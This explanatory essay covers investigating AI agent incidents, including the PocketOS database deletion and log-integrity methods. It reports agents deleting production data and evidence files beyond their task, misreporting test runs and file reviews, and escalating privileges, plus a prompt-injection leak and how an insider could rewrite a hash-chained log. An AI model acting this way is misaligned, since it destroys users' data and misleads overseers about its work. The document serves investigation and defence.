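An AI agent's log can run to hundreds of pages, while a car's event data recorder keeps a few seconds of numbers. The log may hold the user's requests, the files and web pages the agent opened, and every command it ran. An investigator can easily mistake a log that long for a complete account, even when it omits a crucial fact, such as whether a person approved a particular command or whether an instruction from that morning was still in the model's input when the agent acted.

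An agent works in a loop. Software around the model, called the scaffolding, combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever has happened so far into one text. The model adds to this text and may include a call to a tool, such as a command to delete a file. The scaffolding runs the command, appends the result and sends the whole text back to the model. One task can take dozens of these rounds, and the log may omit any part of each.

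### What a usable record contains

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding, and are the same for every user. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

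Each kind of record can reveal some of these causes and not others.

| Record | What it holds | Causes it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | System |
| User's prompts | The request and any later messages | Contextual |
| Outside content | Web pages, emails and files the agent read | Contextual |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote while working out what to do | All three |
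| Responses and actions | Messages to the user, and tool calls with their details | All three |
| Scaffolding logs | What the surrounding software passed on, changed or blocked | System |
| Tool records | Responses, errors, permissions, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual |
| Version, settings and change logs | Which model ran, how the developer had configured it, and recent updates | System, and the others through a replay |

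The EchoLeak vulnerability shows why an investigator needs several kinds of evidence at once. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could identify a contextual factor (a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read) and a system factor (software around the model that neither filtered the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving) from public information. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway, because both would produce the same leak. The model's reasoning text might show which happened, but the public advisories did not include it.

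Companies may soon have a financial reason to keep such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, urges insurers to push for incident reports that cover all three groups of causes.

### What the model had in front of it

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows the limit, the scaffolding drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary, often written by a model. The user's screen may still show the whole conversation.

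Suppose a user tells an agent at nine in the morning not to touch the production database, which holds live customer data. At noon the scaffolding summarises the session and omits that instruction, so it is no longer in the model's input when the agent deletes the database at two. The saved conversation still includes the instruction, so anyone reading it would conclude that the agent had ignored it, which would be a cognitive error, when the cause was the scaffolding. An investigator should therefore ask for the exact text that the scaffolding sent to the model at each step, rather than rely on the chat history alone.

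Reasoning text is often missing too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers and found reasoning text in only 11.5% of them. The median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests the tools saved summaries of the reasoning. Full reasoning text can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 OpenAI research finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating.

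### Retries, handoffs and missing fields

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) name four requirements that a record must meet, besides protection against tampering, before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The auditor must be able to recover what the agent did, place it in context, check it against the rules, and trace who or what set it in motion.

Many logs lack the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent did. For example, an entry may show that the agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back.

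The context of an agent's actions is harder to recover from a log than the actions themselves. In one scenario from Nian and colleagues, a company's agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but doesn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent had tried again with different wording, or that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues report that existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as identifiable stages, so an investigator who finds no retry in such a log can't conclude that there was none.

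Their result about rules is that an auditor can't determine from the log alone whether an agent followed a rule if the rule depends on information that every relevant entry lacks. Suppose an agent needs a user's approval before it deletes a database. The auditor needs to know what the agent deleted, when, and whether anyone approved it first. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't show either that the agent complied or that it broke the rule, and ten thousand more entries without that field would not help.

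Nian and colleagues admit that this result is not deep, but it is useful because it stops people from reading an empty field as a "no". It applies only to what people can establish from the log alone. If the log has no approval field, the user's account may be the best evidence of whether she approved the deletion.

Handoffs between agents can also obscure who gave an instruction. An agent may delegate part of a task to a subagent, which may in turn call another company's software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from the AI developer about its coding agent, explains that the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent. The subagent's log may therefore contain what looks like a user ordering a deletion when no human wrote the order.

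*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, suggests classifying each action by whether the user asked for it directly, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence does not show its origin. Investigators should use the last category freely, because a wrong guess about an action's origin can lead them to blame or clear someone wrongly.

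### Replaying the task

Another way to find a cause is to run the agent again from the same starting point. The investigator needs the exact inputs, model version and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The tools also have to respond as they did during the incident, which usually means building a copy of whatever the agent damaged.

The agent may still act differently, because models can give different outputs for identical inputs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that this happens in practice even at a temperature of zero. Suppose an agent would delete the database in 5% of runs from this starting point. The chance that 20 replays would include no deletion is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Twenty harmless replays are therefore weak evidence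 against a user who insists that the agent deleted the database unprompted.

Replays are better for comparing possible causes. If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs with a misleading error message and in 2 of 100 without it, the message makes deletion more likely. But the agent sometimes deletes the database without the message, so the message may not have caused the original deletion. The OpenClaw study likewise says of reconstruction in general that even complete inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation of what the agent did.

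### What an approval record proves

When an agent has done damage and its log contains an approval record, the company that built the agent will probably point to it. The record usually proves that someone clicked a button, but many logs leave out the details needed to tell whether that person knowingly authorised the damage.

The investigator should try to recover the screen as the person saw it. A person who sees a request to run "cleanup.py" can't tell from the file name that the script deletes customer records. The request should also name the action and its target. In an example from Anthropic's post, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent prepares to force-push, which the user didn't ask for and which can overwrite other people's work.

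Automated classifiers can mistake a user's earlier remarks or approvals for consent to a later action, and investigators may too. Anthropic built a classifier to decide whether each of its agent's actions should go ahead, and tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier let the action through in 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but had made this mistake about consent.

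One permission may also cover many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A log might mark the two-hundredth command of the day as permitted because of a click that morning or in a previous month. Since August 2026, the classifier has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans, so "approved" may mean that no human looked at the action. A good record shows who or what gave permission, when, and for which actions.

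If the log records when the request appeared and when the person clicked to approve it, the time between the two is also worth calculating. Most people read about four words a second, so someone who approved a 60-word request after one second had not read it through, even if she now believes she did.

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what they are shown.

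In an experiment described in the same article, an outside research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and at one point replaced a single permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Even if these testers approved every harmless command, an approval would be only 1.16 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one (100% divided by 86.4%). After 50 requests, the ratio falls to about 1.05. An approval from someone in that position is almost no evidence that they read the command and thought it looked safe.

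Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for such requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own data. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

Someone may have been supervising an agent even if its log shows few or no approvals. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often. An investigator should check the log for interruptions before concluding that nobody was watching.

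### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The hosting company Railway held the database. An agent from the software company Replit had already deleted a user's production database in July 2025.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X the next day. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a login credential failed to match. By his account, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know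 that it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars that Saturday, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

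Railway then published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent the request, but his account differs from the first on other points. He adds that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, while the older route the agent used deleted immediately.

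| Point | Crane | Railway | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The token's reach | Every token had full power, and nothing warned him | Narrower tokens existed, but the process did not make the choice obvious | The options and wording on screen when he created the token |
| How the agent came to have it | It found the token in an unrelated file | The chief executive said the agent was "granted" it; Abdelwahab said it found it | The agent's log of the files it opened |
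| The backups | Stored in the same volume, and deleted with it | Further copies existed off-site, and the deletion made backups look unavailable | Railway's storage records |

Both companies had an interest in their own version of events. Crane's customers were blaming him, and Railway was selling its service to people who use AI agents.

Crane was wrong about the loss. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway had restored the data by the Monday, about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. Nothing suggests that Crane had lied. Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable, and more than 30 hours after the deletion its staff still couldn't tell him whether they could recover anything.

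His post also contradicts itself. He quotes Cooper's reply to his public message, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. He may have meant a fuller response. An investigator would ask him what he meant, and would not reject the rest of his account because of this contradiction.

PocketOS's role is also in dispute. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X thought the user could be equally to blame. In an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Crane accepted that it was a mistake to keep a production key on a company computer, but said the vendors' safeguards "are not there".

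Cursor's role is the hardest to assess. In his post, Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and argues that they failed. He doesn't say whether he had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. Cursor's settings and scaffolding logs would show whether he had, and whether any guardrail checked the request. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic since the data came back.

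There is less evidence about the model than the coverage suggested. Crane published the command and what the agent wrote afterwards, but not the full session. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) states that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, but that is one of several possible cognitive errors.

### What the agent's "confession" proves

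After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. Its answer became the most famous part of the story. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing".

The statements in the answer vary widely in their value as evidence. They include the claims that Crane had never asked for a deletion and that the agent had not read Railway's documentation first. Anyone with the full log could check both claims without relying on the confession.

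The part of the agent's answer about rules is partly wrong. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but it had deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command. It reasonably argued that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, but that makes the deletion at most a breach of the rule's spirit. One report in the AI Incident Database described the rule as an explicit ban on all destructive commands without the user's approval. The sentence the agent quoted contains no such ban, though the actual system prompt may.

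It is still unclear why the agent deleted the volume. If it mistakenly assumed that the volume belonged to staging, the remedy might be clearer labels. If it considered deleting live data an acceptable fix, the remedy would be quite different. The confession supports the first explanation, but the agent wrote it in reply to a user who had just lost his database.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why a model's account of its own decision is weak evidence of the reason for it. When asked to explain itself, the model runs a new computation on the text so far, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the original decision. The model may construct a plausible story from the transcript, as an outsider could.

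*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how researchers test a model's stated reasons. They add a single factor to the input, then check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The model wrote that reasoning before answering, and an explanation written afterwards has even less connection to the decision.

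*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of this kind are poorly suited to models' explanations of their own decisions, partly because a model may explain the same decision differently on another run. If that is right, researchers may have mismeasured how often models misstate their reasons. But the objection gives an investigator no more reason to trust a model's admission of fault from a single run.

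The wording of a question can also change an agent's answer. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation and then tried to gain wider privileges, until a permission block stopped it. Unprompted, the agent reported a technical failure caused by missing software. In a later structured debrief, it described a breach of policy. The paper recommends structured questions for this reason. But the questions may have supplied the new interpretation, as a leading question can with a human witness, so the second account isn't necessarily more accurate than the first.

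A person's admission carries weight partly because making it can harm them, as it did George McGee in the Key Largo case. An agent faces no such harm, and developers train models to be agreeable to users. In September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files and then apologised, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In November another agent attributed the loss of a law professor's files to "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. An investigator shouldn't accept an agent's own finding of carelessness, because that is a judgement about fault.

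### Whether agents report their actions accurately

Research from 2026 provides little evidence that an agent reports what it did more reliably than why it did it, even though its actions are usually still in its input.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with the logs of the same sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to omit most actions, but some reports also made claims that the logs didn't support, which is more worrying. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, though the log showed only text searches of the test files and no test run. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command.

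The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching couldn't link to an action, and found support in the log for 36. The share among all claims is probably higher, since this sample left out the claims that matching could link. They also found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. Investigators should therefore be especially wary when a report describes an orderly process but the session was disorderly.

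*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those runs, its report was misleading because it claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. The agent explicitly and falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs. Even if it also claimed one in all 366 runs where it did open every file, fewer than half of these claims would have been true.

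That test was lenient because it counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. Nobody had pressured the agents to lie, and the files were small enough for the models to process. The misleading reports also hid failures. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

An agent's final report can omit or deny what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a planted file could run in place of a genuine software component. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents wrote about a risk during 46 of them but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, and some of those reports wrongly denied that the code had run. In two trials, an agent deleted or overwrote the file showing that the code had run. A separate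 log of file system changes still showed what had happened, which is a good reason to keep a record that doesn't depend on the agent.

*AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave and found that their answers only partly matched what they did. An agent's statement that it always asks before deleting is therefore weak evidence that it asked in a particular case.

### Using an explanation as a lead

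*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, treats self-reports as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". On this strict view, the confession in the PocketOS case is another output of the system, and an investigator should ask what produced it, just as they would ask what produced the deletion.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues for keeping agents' accounts of their reasoning, while conceding that a model may invent a coherent story after the fact or write plausible but empty phrases. It compares these accounts to doctors' case notes, which are useful even though they are self-reported, and points out that an account must be saved before anyone can test it against other records.

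These positions are compatible in practice. Investigators can use an explanation to decide where to look without treating it as proof. The PocketOS confession, for example, is a reason to check whether staging and production shared a volume, whatever led the agent to write it. But the comparison with case notes goes too far for a confession, because a doctor writes notes during treatment, usually before anyone has complained. Reasoning text from before the deletion is closer to a case note and deserves more weight.

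Before asking an agent for an explanation, an investigator should save the log and cut off the agent's tools, because an agent that is still running may destroy evidence while trying to repair the damage. The investigator should question a copy of the session so that the questions don't become part of the original. The questions should be open-ended, as they would be for a human witness, and should be put to several fresh copies to see which details stay the same.

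It also helps to give the transcript to a different model and ask it to explain the actions as if they were its own. If it writes much the same confession as the agent did, a reader could have got everything in the agent's confession from the transcript. If the agent's confession includes a detail that isn't in the transcript, such as a second file containing a token, that detail is worth searching for. If the file exists, the log is probably incomplete, and if it doesn't, the agent probably made it up.

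## Testing whether a log is intact and complete

Checking an agent's explanation against its log is useful only if the log is intact, complete and accurate. The log is intact if nobody has changed its entries since the machine wrote them, complete if no relevant event is missing, and accurate if each entry correctly describes what happened.

A log can have perfect integrity and still be inaccurate and incomplete. Suppose an agent needs a user's permission to delete anything, but a bug makes its software record "user approved" whenever a request goes unanswered for a minute. The software also records nothing when the agent deletes files through a second tool. If the operator immediately copies each entry to storage that nobody can alter, an examiner can prove that no entry has changed. The log will still contain an approval that nobody gave and omit deletions that took place. A company that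 calls its log tamper-proof is therefore making a claim only about its integrity.

Gaps like the missing deletions have occurred in widely used products. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that in July 2025 a security researcher, Zack Korman, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without recording the access in the customer's audit log. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw on 17 August and chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. A company that checked its log in September to see who had read a confidential file in July might have found no entry, and would have had no reason to doubt the log.

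Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, according to *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026). Some of these actions affected how people shared agents and whether the agents kept logs. If the log for those four weeks shows no change to a setting, that is very weak evidence that nobody changed it.

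### A chain of three entries

Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) starts from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to alter an entry without leaving a mark. Someone can edit a digital file without leaving a trace, so the paper proposes linking each record to the one before it with a hash, a short string that changes if the data does. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later used the same idea in a scheme for machine logs.

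In the log below, each entry stores an event, the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash, which the software calculates from the other two. The hashes are invented and shortened; real ones are often 64 characters long.

| Entry | Event | Previous entry's hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:01 Agent asks to delete volume 7 | 0000 | a91f |
| 2 | 14:02 User clicks "deny" | a91f | 3c7e |
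| 3 | 14:03 Agent deletes volume 7 | 3c7e | 58d0 |

Now suppose that an employee of the company that built the agent wants the user to take the blame.

1. The employee changes "deny" to "approve" in entry 2. An examiner who recalculates that entry's hash gets e4b2, but the log still lists 3c7e, so the edit is obvious.
2. The employee replaces 3c7e with e4b2. Entry 2 now passes the check, but entry 3 still gives 3c7e as the previous entry's hash.
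3. The employee corrects entry 3 as well. That changes what entry 3 contains, so its own hash becomes 77a6, and the employee writes that in too.

Every link now matches, and the log shows an approval. Because of the chain, the employee had to rewrite everything after the edit, but a computer can do that quickly even for a long log. Hash chaining therefore exposes edits by someone who can change only single entries, but not by an insider who can rewrite the whole file.

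But the forged chain ends in 77a6 instead of the original 58d0. Anyone outside the company who received 58d0 before the edit can prove that the log has changed. They need only that one hash, because it depends on every earlier entry.

Cutting entries off the end of the log is easier than editing them. If the employee removes entry 3, the first two entries still match each other.

### Leaving a hash with somebody else

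Haber and Stornetta designed a timestamping service that certifies hashes without having to store them. A customer sends only the hash of a document, so the contents stay private. The service returns a signed, numbered certificate with the time and some details of the previous customer's certificate. A dishonest service could backdate a document only by working the document's hash into certificates that other customers already hold.

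Haber and Stornetta wrote that the one remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. They also proposed a scheme that needs no central service, in which the document's hash determines which participants must sign as witnesses. A forger would need a hash that selected only dishonest witnesses. If one participant in ten is dishonest and each timestamp needs 20 witnesses, finding one takes about 10²⁰ attempts on average.

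Publishing the latest hash in a newspaper also makes a fake chain much harder to pass off, because a forger would have to change every surviving copy. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with that day's hash in the New York Times.

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when somebody made it. If a company sends out its latest hash at midnight, an employee has almost ten hours to rewrite the record of what happened at 14:03. The investigator should therefore ask whether the company sends out its hashes and how often.

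A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if somebody checks it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that the organisation keeping the log might be dishonest. In their design, the organisation signs a new hash of the whole log after each event, and outside auditors collect these hashes and demand proof that they are consistent. The auditors must also compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest organisation could show each of them a different version of the log.

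With a simple chain of hashes, proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million can take 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced this by arranging the hashes as a tree. They combined the hashes in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, until one hash covered the whole log. Proving that an event is in the log then requires only the hashes along one path through the tree, which came to three kilobytes in their prototype.

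### Signatures and missing numbers

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that an entry was signed with the matching private key and has not changed since. But if the employee in the example can use the company's private key, he can also sign the rewritten chain.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, addresses what happens when an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it with a one-way calculation, and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives at 14:30 can find the current key but cannot work backwards to the key used at 14:02, so he cannot forge the 14:02 entry.

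A trusted second machine holds the starting key and can recalculate all the others to check the log. But whoever runs that machine could also use those keys to forge entries, so it should not belong to anyone whose conduct is in dispute.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that nothing can protect entries the machine writes after an intruder has taken over, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Their log ends with a closing record, so a log without one is suspicious. Machines can also store each other's latest hashes, so a forger who rewrites one log has to rewrite the others too.

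Kelsey wrote that these logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a mailing list message that Travis H. (2006) answered in *Interesting bit of a quote*. A machine that signs a false statement produces a false entry with a valid signature.

Sequence numbers are a simple way to expose deletions. If a log jumps from entry 4,212 to entry 4,214, entry 4,213 is missing. Hash-chained records can also show when a gap occurred. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, provides a command that checks its activity logs against signed digest files. If a digest file is missing or invalid, the command reports the period it could not validate. Entries outside that period may still be good evidence.

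Numbering log entries does not reveal all missing information. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot produced an empty log entry. An empty entry would be numbered like any other, so the sequence would have no gap. An event that never reaches the logging software gets no number, so it leaves no gap either.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of an agent's log from 0 to 3. The last column below adds what an insider could still do at each level.

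| Level | Protection | What an insider could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | No way to detect a change | Change anything |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them | Alter the contents of an entry, if they can reach the storage |
| 2: hash-chained | Editing an entry breaks the later links | Rewrite the whole chain |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | Sign a rewritten chain, if they control the key |

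Level 3 therefore provides weaker evidence when the company under investigation holds the signing key. If a company sends the latest hash of a level 2 log to an outside body every minute, that log may be better evidence than a signed log kept only inside the company.

Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed is a weak reason to omit it. They describe a tool that intercepts each action an agent tries to take, checks it against a policy, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the tool added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, a session of 60 actions would last about half a second longer.

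The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole check, so logging alone must take less. The researchers built the tool themselves and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the result.

If a company signs its April log in May, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since then, but not that nobody changed it earlier. An investigator who receives a signed export should find out when the company signed it, because the date may fall after the incident.

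### When the suspects write the record

Most of these methods assume that the right events reach the log. *HANSARD*, the August 2026 proposal for investigating multi-agent systems, assumes instead that "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent may leave things out of its own log, and agents with write access can alter the systems around them. The people who run the logging may also have reasons to omit or invent entries.

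The proposal therefore moves recording from the agents to separate components called witnesses. An agent must go through a witness whenever it calls the model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates a task. Each witness keeps its signing key in protected hardware, numbers the entries on every channel, chains them together, and continuously publishes hashes. If someone later removes an entry, there is a gap in the numbering.

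Before the system starts work, its operator also seals and publishes a list of the channels that the witnesses record and the known channels that they don't. If a log is missing, the list would help an investigator tell whether it disappeared or nobody had planned to keep it. The operator would keep the hashes for years, even after deleting the contents. If another copy turned up during a lawsuit, an examiner could check it against the old hash.

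The main limit is that witnesses record only what passes through them. If a supervisor tells an operator by phone to approve a deletion, the log will show the approval but no sign that a call is missing. The same is true when agents influence each other through an unrecorded channel. *HANSARD* states that tamper-evident logging proves "integrity, never completeness", and claims completeness for its own design only on the channels that its witnesses cover.

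The design also cannot protect against a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. The dishonesty can only show up as a conflict with another organisation's records, so the design depends on several organisations taking part.

*HANSARD* describes an architecture that nobody has yet built, and reports no tests. It leaves open whether the overhead would be acceptable at normal working speeds. The 8.3-millisecond result is encouraging for tool use, one of the five recording points, but does not show the combined overhead of all five.

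*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tested a related design, though only in simulation. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, so a deleted message leaves citations that point to nothing. When the researchers added forged entries to the signed record, every forgery failed the check and the findings did not change. When they added the same forgeries to a copy without signatures or hashes, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. The system did not prevent deletions, but it flagged each one and named the author of the missing message.

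The researchers also moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel. The analysis then missed causes that accounted for 0.157 on their 0-to-1 scale of responsibility, but it did not shift that responsibility onto anyone else. These results depend on nobody stealing a signing key, which is easier to guarantee in a simulation than in a company.

### Checking a log after an incident

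The logs that investigators examine usually have few of these protections. Investigators can still run five checks, and should do so on a copy after preserving the original.

1. **Compare the clocks.** Suppose the agent's log puts a deletion at 14:03:05 and the user's laptop puts her approval at 14:03:40. The agent seems to have acted without permission. But if the laptop's clock was 50 seconds fast, she approved the deletion 15 seconds before it happened. An event that both machines recorded, such as a login, shows the difference between the clocks, and a second one some hours later shows whether the difference is growing. A chained log gives some help even when its clock is wrong, because the links fix the order in which the machine wrote the entries.

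2. **Look for missing numbers.** The investigator should list every break in the sequence, including a missing start or end, and find out what happened around it. A restart can reset the numbering innocently. If the log has no numbers, an unusual silence may be the only sign of a gap, such as an agent that acts every few seconds and then apparently does nothing for ten minutes before a deletion.

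3. **Find out who could write to the log.** This means everyone and everything with the power to add, change or remove entries: administrators, suppliers, anyone who can use the signing key, and the agent itself. The investigator should check actual permissions and not rely on the organisation chart. In the Post Office cases, the supplier's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. If a party to the dispute could rewrite the log without leaving a trace, the log's agreement with that party's story adds little.

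4. **Match it against a record that another organisation holds.** After an incident like the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company's list of incoming requests is a good check on the coding agent's log. The comparison should run both ways. A request that appears only in the host's records suggests that the agent's log is incomplete or that something else used the same credential. One that appears only in the agent's log may have failed on the way, or the agent's software may have recorded an action that never took place. The second record has to come from the other organisation's own systems and not be a copy of the agent's log.

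5. **Create a known test event.** The investigator performs a harmless action of the disputed kind, such as deleting a dummy file, notes the exact time, and sees what the log records. This is the most direct test of accuracy, and can reveal gaps that leave no break in the numbering. It needs the software version that was running during the incident. Anyone who tested Microsoft 365 Copilot after the fix of 17 August would have learned little about its July log. As with replays of an agent's task, a few successes are weak evidence if the fault is intermittent.

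## Why investigators tend to believe the log

Investigators who already believe a log don't run these checks on it. From 1999, people who ran British post offices kept telling the Post Office, the state-owned company that operated the network, that its accounting log was wrong. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them instead of finding out whether they were right.

### What the subpostmasters said

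Subpostmasters run Post Office branches under contract, usually alongside a shop. ICL, later renamed Fujitsu after its owner, supplied the Post Office's new accounting system, Horizon. At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with the amounts expected from its records. If the cash was short, the Post Office expected them to pay the difference.

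Many subpostmasters described counting carefully, seeing a shortfall on the screen that they couldn't explain, and ringing the helpline, where some remembered hearing that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, said she followed the helpline's instructions and watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, for signing off cash she didn't have, after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge for which its own investigator had found no evidence. Because the false shortfall had led to the charges, pleas like hers were not independent evidence that the log was right, though they seemed to outsiders to confirm it.

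Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. The Post Office brought about 700 of these, and the Crown Prosecution Service and other bodies brought the rest. English law allows companies to prosecute, so the Post Office was often the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once.

### How the courts reasoned

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline dozens of times about shortfalls that came to roughly £25,000. The Post Office sued him for the money, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge reasoned that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He couldn't, and the judge concluded that the Horizon accounting system had been "working properly in all material respects". Legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted Castleton.

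Seema Misra, who ran a post office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing £74,609. She had admitted false accounting but denied taking any money. The judge told the jury there was no direct evidence that she had, and asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a "tried and tested" system in use at thousands of post offices. They convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

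The argument that Horizon worked in thousands of post offices does little to show that it was right about one branch, although it sounds strong. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software corrupts one balance in a thousand. It would be right 99.9% of the time and still produce 144 false balances a year. Investigators visit the branches with bad figures, so those errors would be heavily over-represented among the cases that reached court.

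### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

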